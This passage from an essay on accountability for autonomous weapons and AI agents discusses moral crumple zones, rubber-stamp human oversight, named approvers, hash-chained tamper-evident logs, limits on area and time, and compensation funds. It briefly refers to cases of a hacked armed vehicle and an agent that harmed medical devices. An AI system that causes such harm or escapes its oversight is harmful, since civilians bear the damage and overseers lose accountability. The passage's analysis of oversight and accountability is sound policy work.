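Even if the state argues that the enemy fired the gun, its own decision to return the vehicle to duty with the gun unlocked may have been a failure to take precautions. Investigators would need the corrupted software and the original camera images to compare with what the operator saw. Without this evidence, they could not tell an intrusion from an ordinary recognition error, and the vehicle's owner would have a reason to blame a hacker. If nobody can identify the intruder, the party most at fault cannot be held responsible.

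### The moral crumple zone

In that case the log would record that the operator approved the shot, and hurried investigators might stop there. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the machine and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had suddenly left them with a confusing emergency.

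Longo cites Ben Green's argument that rules requiring a human in the loop may encourage people to rubber-stamp what the machine proposes, while moving responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff. Longo also cites four conditions for effective oversight: the supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions.

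It would be unfair to blame the operator of the armed vehicle, who had the power to refuse but no access to the facts. The colonel could have asked how old the data was and did not, so being the last person in the chain is not an excuse by itself. Responsibility also depends on whether the person could realistically refuse, because a supervisor who loses their post for slowing things down has little power.

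Longo reports that operators can feel deep remorse even when they broke no procedure and nobody holds them responsible.

Human Rights Watch warns that operators who expect programmers and manufacturers to bear the responsibility may use autonomous weapons more readily in dangerous situations.

### Named approvers

One remedy is to require named people to sign for each part of the delegation before the system is used. An engineer would sign for the error rate, a tester for the conditions tested, and a commander for the area and time of use. This addresses the confusion in the attack-plan case, where everyone thought someone else had checked. If an official had been required to sign that the agent would not touch medical devices, they would probably have asked how it recognised such devices.

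In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Volunteering does not give that person control, and a court should not convict them of a crime they did not commit. But they could resign, apologise and explain, as a minister may do after a department's failure, and the prospect of having to do so would give them a strong reason to ask hard questions beforehand.

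The person who signs must have the authority to refuse or delay the weapon. If a general can have a lieutenant sign instead, the rule again shifts blame to someone with little control over the decision.

### Tamper-evident logs

No log is tamper-proof, but engineers can make changes easy to detect. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, such as an inspector general.

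This proves that nobody changed the record, not that the record was true. The armed vehicle might accurately record a false picture, so the log must include the raw data as well as what the operator saw. Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin argued in a 2022 report for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that tracing an autonomous weapon's effects back to the people who developed and used it deserves more attention as a practical requirement. In the hospital case, even a perfect log would not help the families unless someone outside the agency had a right to see it.

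### Limits on area and time

Limits are the strongest answer to Matthias because they make the consequences easier to foresee. If the drone that mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a missile launcher meets two civilian trucks per square kilometre each hour, it will examine 20 in a one-hour search of ten square kilometres and make 0.02 mistakes on average. In a six-hour search of 100 square kilometres, it will examine 1,200 and make 1.2. A commander who chooses the larger and longer search can hardly claim afterwards that a mistake was unforeseeable.

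The calculation depends on an error rate measured in similar surroundings, and the swarm case shows that the limits must apply to the whole group. The limits do not protect against wrong data, since the planning software struck exactly where the colonel had agreed.

### Compensation funds

A state could set up a fund that pays for proven harm without waiting to establish fault. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments of this kind to civilians harmed by its operations, but the department has used little of the money. The payments are voluntary, so families have no right to them.

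A fund with fixed rules would help the victims in all four cases, including the market case, where nobody may be at fault. Taking the money from the responsible service's budget instead of general taxation would preserve some deterrence. To meet Human Rights Watch's objection, the fund should not require families to give up a prosecution or a lawsuit. It would also need to notify people who may have a claim, because a family that thinks an old pump simply broke will not apply.
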